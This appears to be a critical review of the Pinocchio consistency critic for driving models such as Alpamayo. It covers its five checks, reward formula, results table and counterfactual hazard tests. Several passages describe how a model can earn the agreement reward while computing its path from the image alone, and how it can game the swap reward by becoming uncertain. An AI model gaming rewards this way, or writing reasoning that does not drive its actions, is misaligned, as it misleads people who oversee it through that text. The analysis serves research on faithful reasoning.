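Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 driving samples before and after reinforcement learning to find out whether better paths come with better reasoning. An annotator judged whether the two reasoning texts for each sample differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways path error improved most reliably where the annotator preferred the newer text, but it also improved in some cases where the older text was better and in some where the texts were similar and neither fitted the scene. This suggests that the path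 can improve without help from the text. The comparison can't show that the path doesn't depend on the text, because the training changed the whole model.

They then trained Pinocchio, a critic that judges five relationships in a driving model's output:

- whether the scene description fits the image;
- whether the justification follows from the scene;
- whether the decision follows from the justification;
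- whether the path carries out the decision;
- whether the path fits the justification.

Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 40,000 examples for this purpose, some with deliberately inserted contradictions. On 100 examples that four people also labelled, it agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check and excluding ties. One check is supposed to compare the justification with the scene description, but Gemini's instructions were to compare it with the image and ignore the description. The labels therefore don't test the link between the first two steps of the reasoning.

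The reward is the sum of the logarithms of the critic's five probabilities that a relationship is consistent. If all five are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one falls to 0.01, the sum falls to −5.03, so a single clear contradiction outweighs the other four terms. The full reward also includes terms for an accurate path and correct formatting. The researchers trained on driving scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany.

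| Training reward | Path error (m) | Passed every check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Match with a reference answer | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Path less likely with swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9 |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 |

Pinocchio scored 61.4% for faithfulness. The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are its leads, in percentage points, over the models trained with the reference and accurate-path rewards. On American scenes, its lead over the reference reward was only 2.4 points. Gemini judged these results, and the critic used to train the planner had also learned from Gemini. Pinocchio did better on the checks that involve the path, but the model trained with the reference reward described the scene correctly more often (76.9% against 69.2%).

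### Earning the reward without using the text

The reward for an accurate path did not depend on the text, but it raised the share of outputs that passed every check from 27.7% to 43.4%. One likely reason is that the text often described sensible driving, and more accurate paths matched it more often. Agreement can therefore improve without the path depending more on the text.

A model can satisfy a reward for agreement in a similar way. Suppose it recognises a red light, writes "stop for the red light" and plans a path that stops, but computes the path from the image alone. The output passes all five checks. Further training could make the text describe the path more accurately without making the path depend on the text. This is possible even though the text comes first, because the model's hidden activations may already contain information about what it will do.

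Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent output can hide a bypass. They argue that consistency is still necessary for faithfulness, but this holds only if faithfulness includes correct meaning. For example, a car that brakes because its text wrongly mentions a pedestrian fails the check against the image, even though its braking depends on the text. A car that always turns left after writing "turn right" also depends on its text.

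They also describe a test for a bypass, which keeps the image, changes the decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right", and checks whether the path turns right. They consider this generally impractical to optimise for directly, but it is practical after training, since other researchers have already edited the reasoning of driving models in hundreds of scenes.

The counterfactual test reported with the Pinocchio planner used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fallen cyclist, to images of 66 driving scenes. An output succeeded if the text identified the hazard, the path responded to it, and the two were consistent. The planner succeeded in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement therefore amounts to about five scenes against three.

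When text and path were scored separately, the Pinocchio planner's path responded properly to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8%), but its text did so in only 12 (18.2%). The path therefore responded properly in at least nine scenes where the text did not. In those scenes, information about the hazard probably reached the path directly from the image, bypassing the text.

Another reward in the table does change the text. It compares how probable the model's own path is after its own reasoning and after five pieces of reasoning that call for different manoeuvres. The model earns more if the swapped reasoning makes its original path less likely. This rewards dependence more directly than Pinocchio does, but the resulting model passed every check only 43.9% of the time. The checks measure agreement, not dependence, so the low score doesn't show that the reward failed. The model might respond to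 edited text more than the Pinocchio planner does, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The swap reward has the same weakness as ARC's penalty. A model can earn it by becoming less certain whenever the reasoning looks unfamiliar, without shifting its path towards the manoeuvre that the new text describes. A stronger reward would require the path to follow the new decision, much as the preference training by Somov and colleagues rewarded answers that followed an edited intermediate.

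In a car, such a reward could be dangerous. A planner that always followed its text would accelerate towards a pedestrian if the text wrongly described the road as clear. Designers could let the planner keep using the images so that it can override a dangerous instruction, but the path would then no longer depend on the text alone. They would need to test separately whether the path follows harmless edits to the text and whether the planner overrides dangerous ones.
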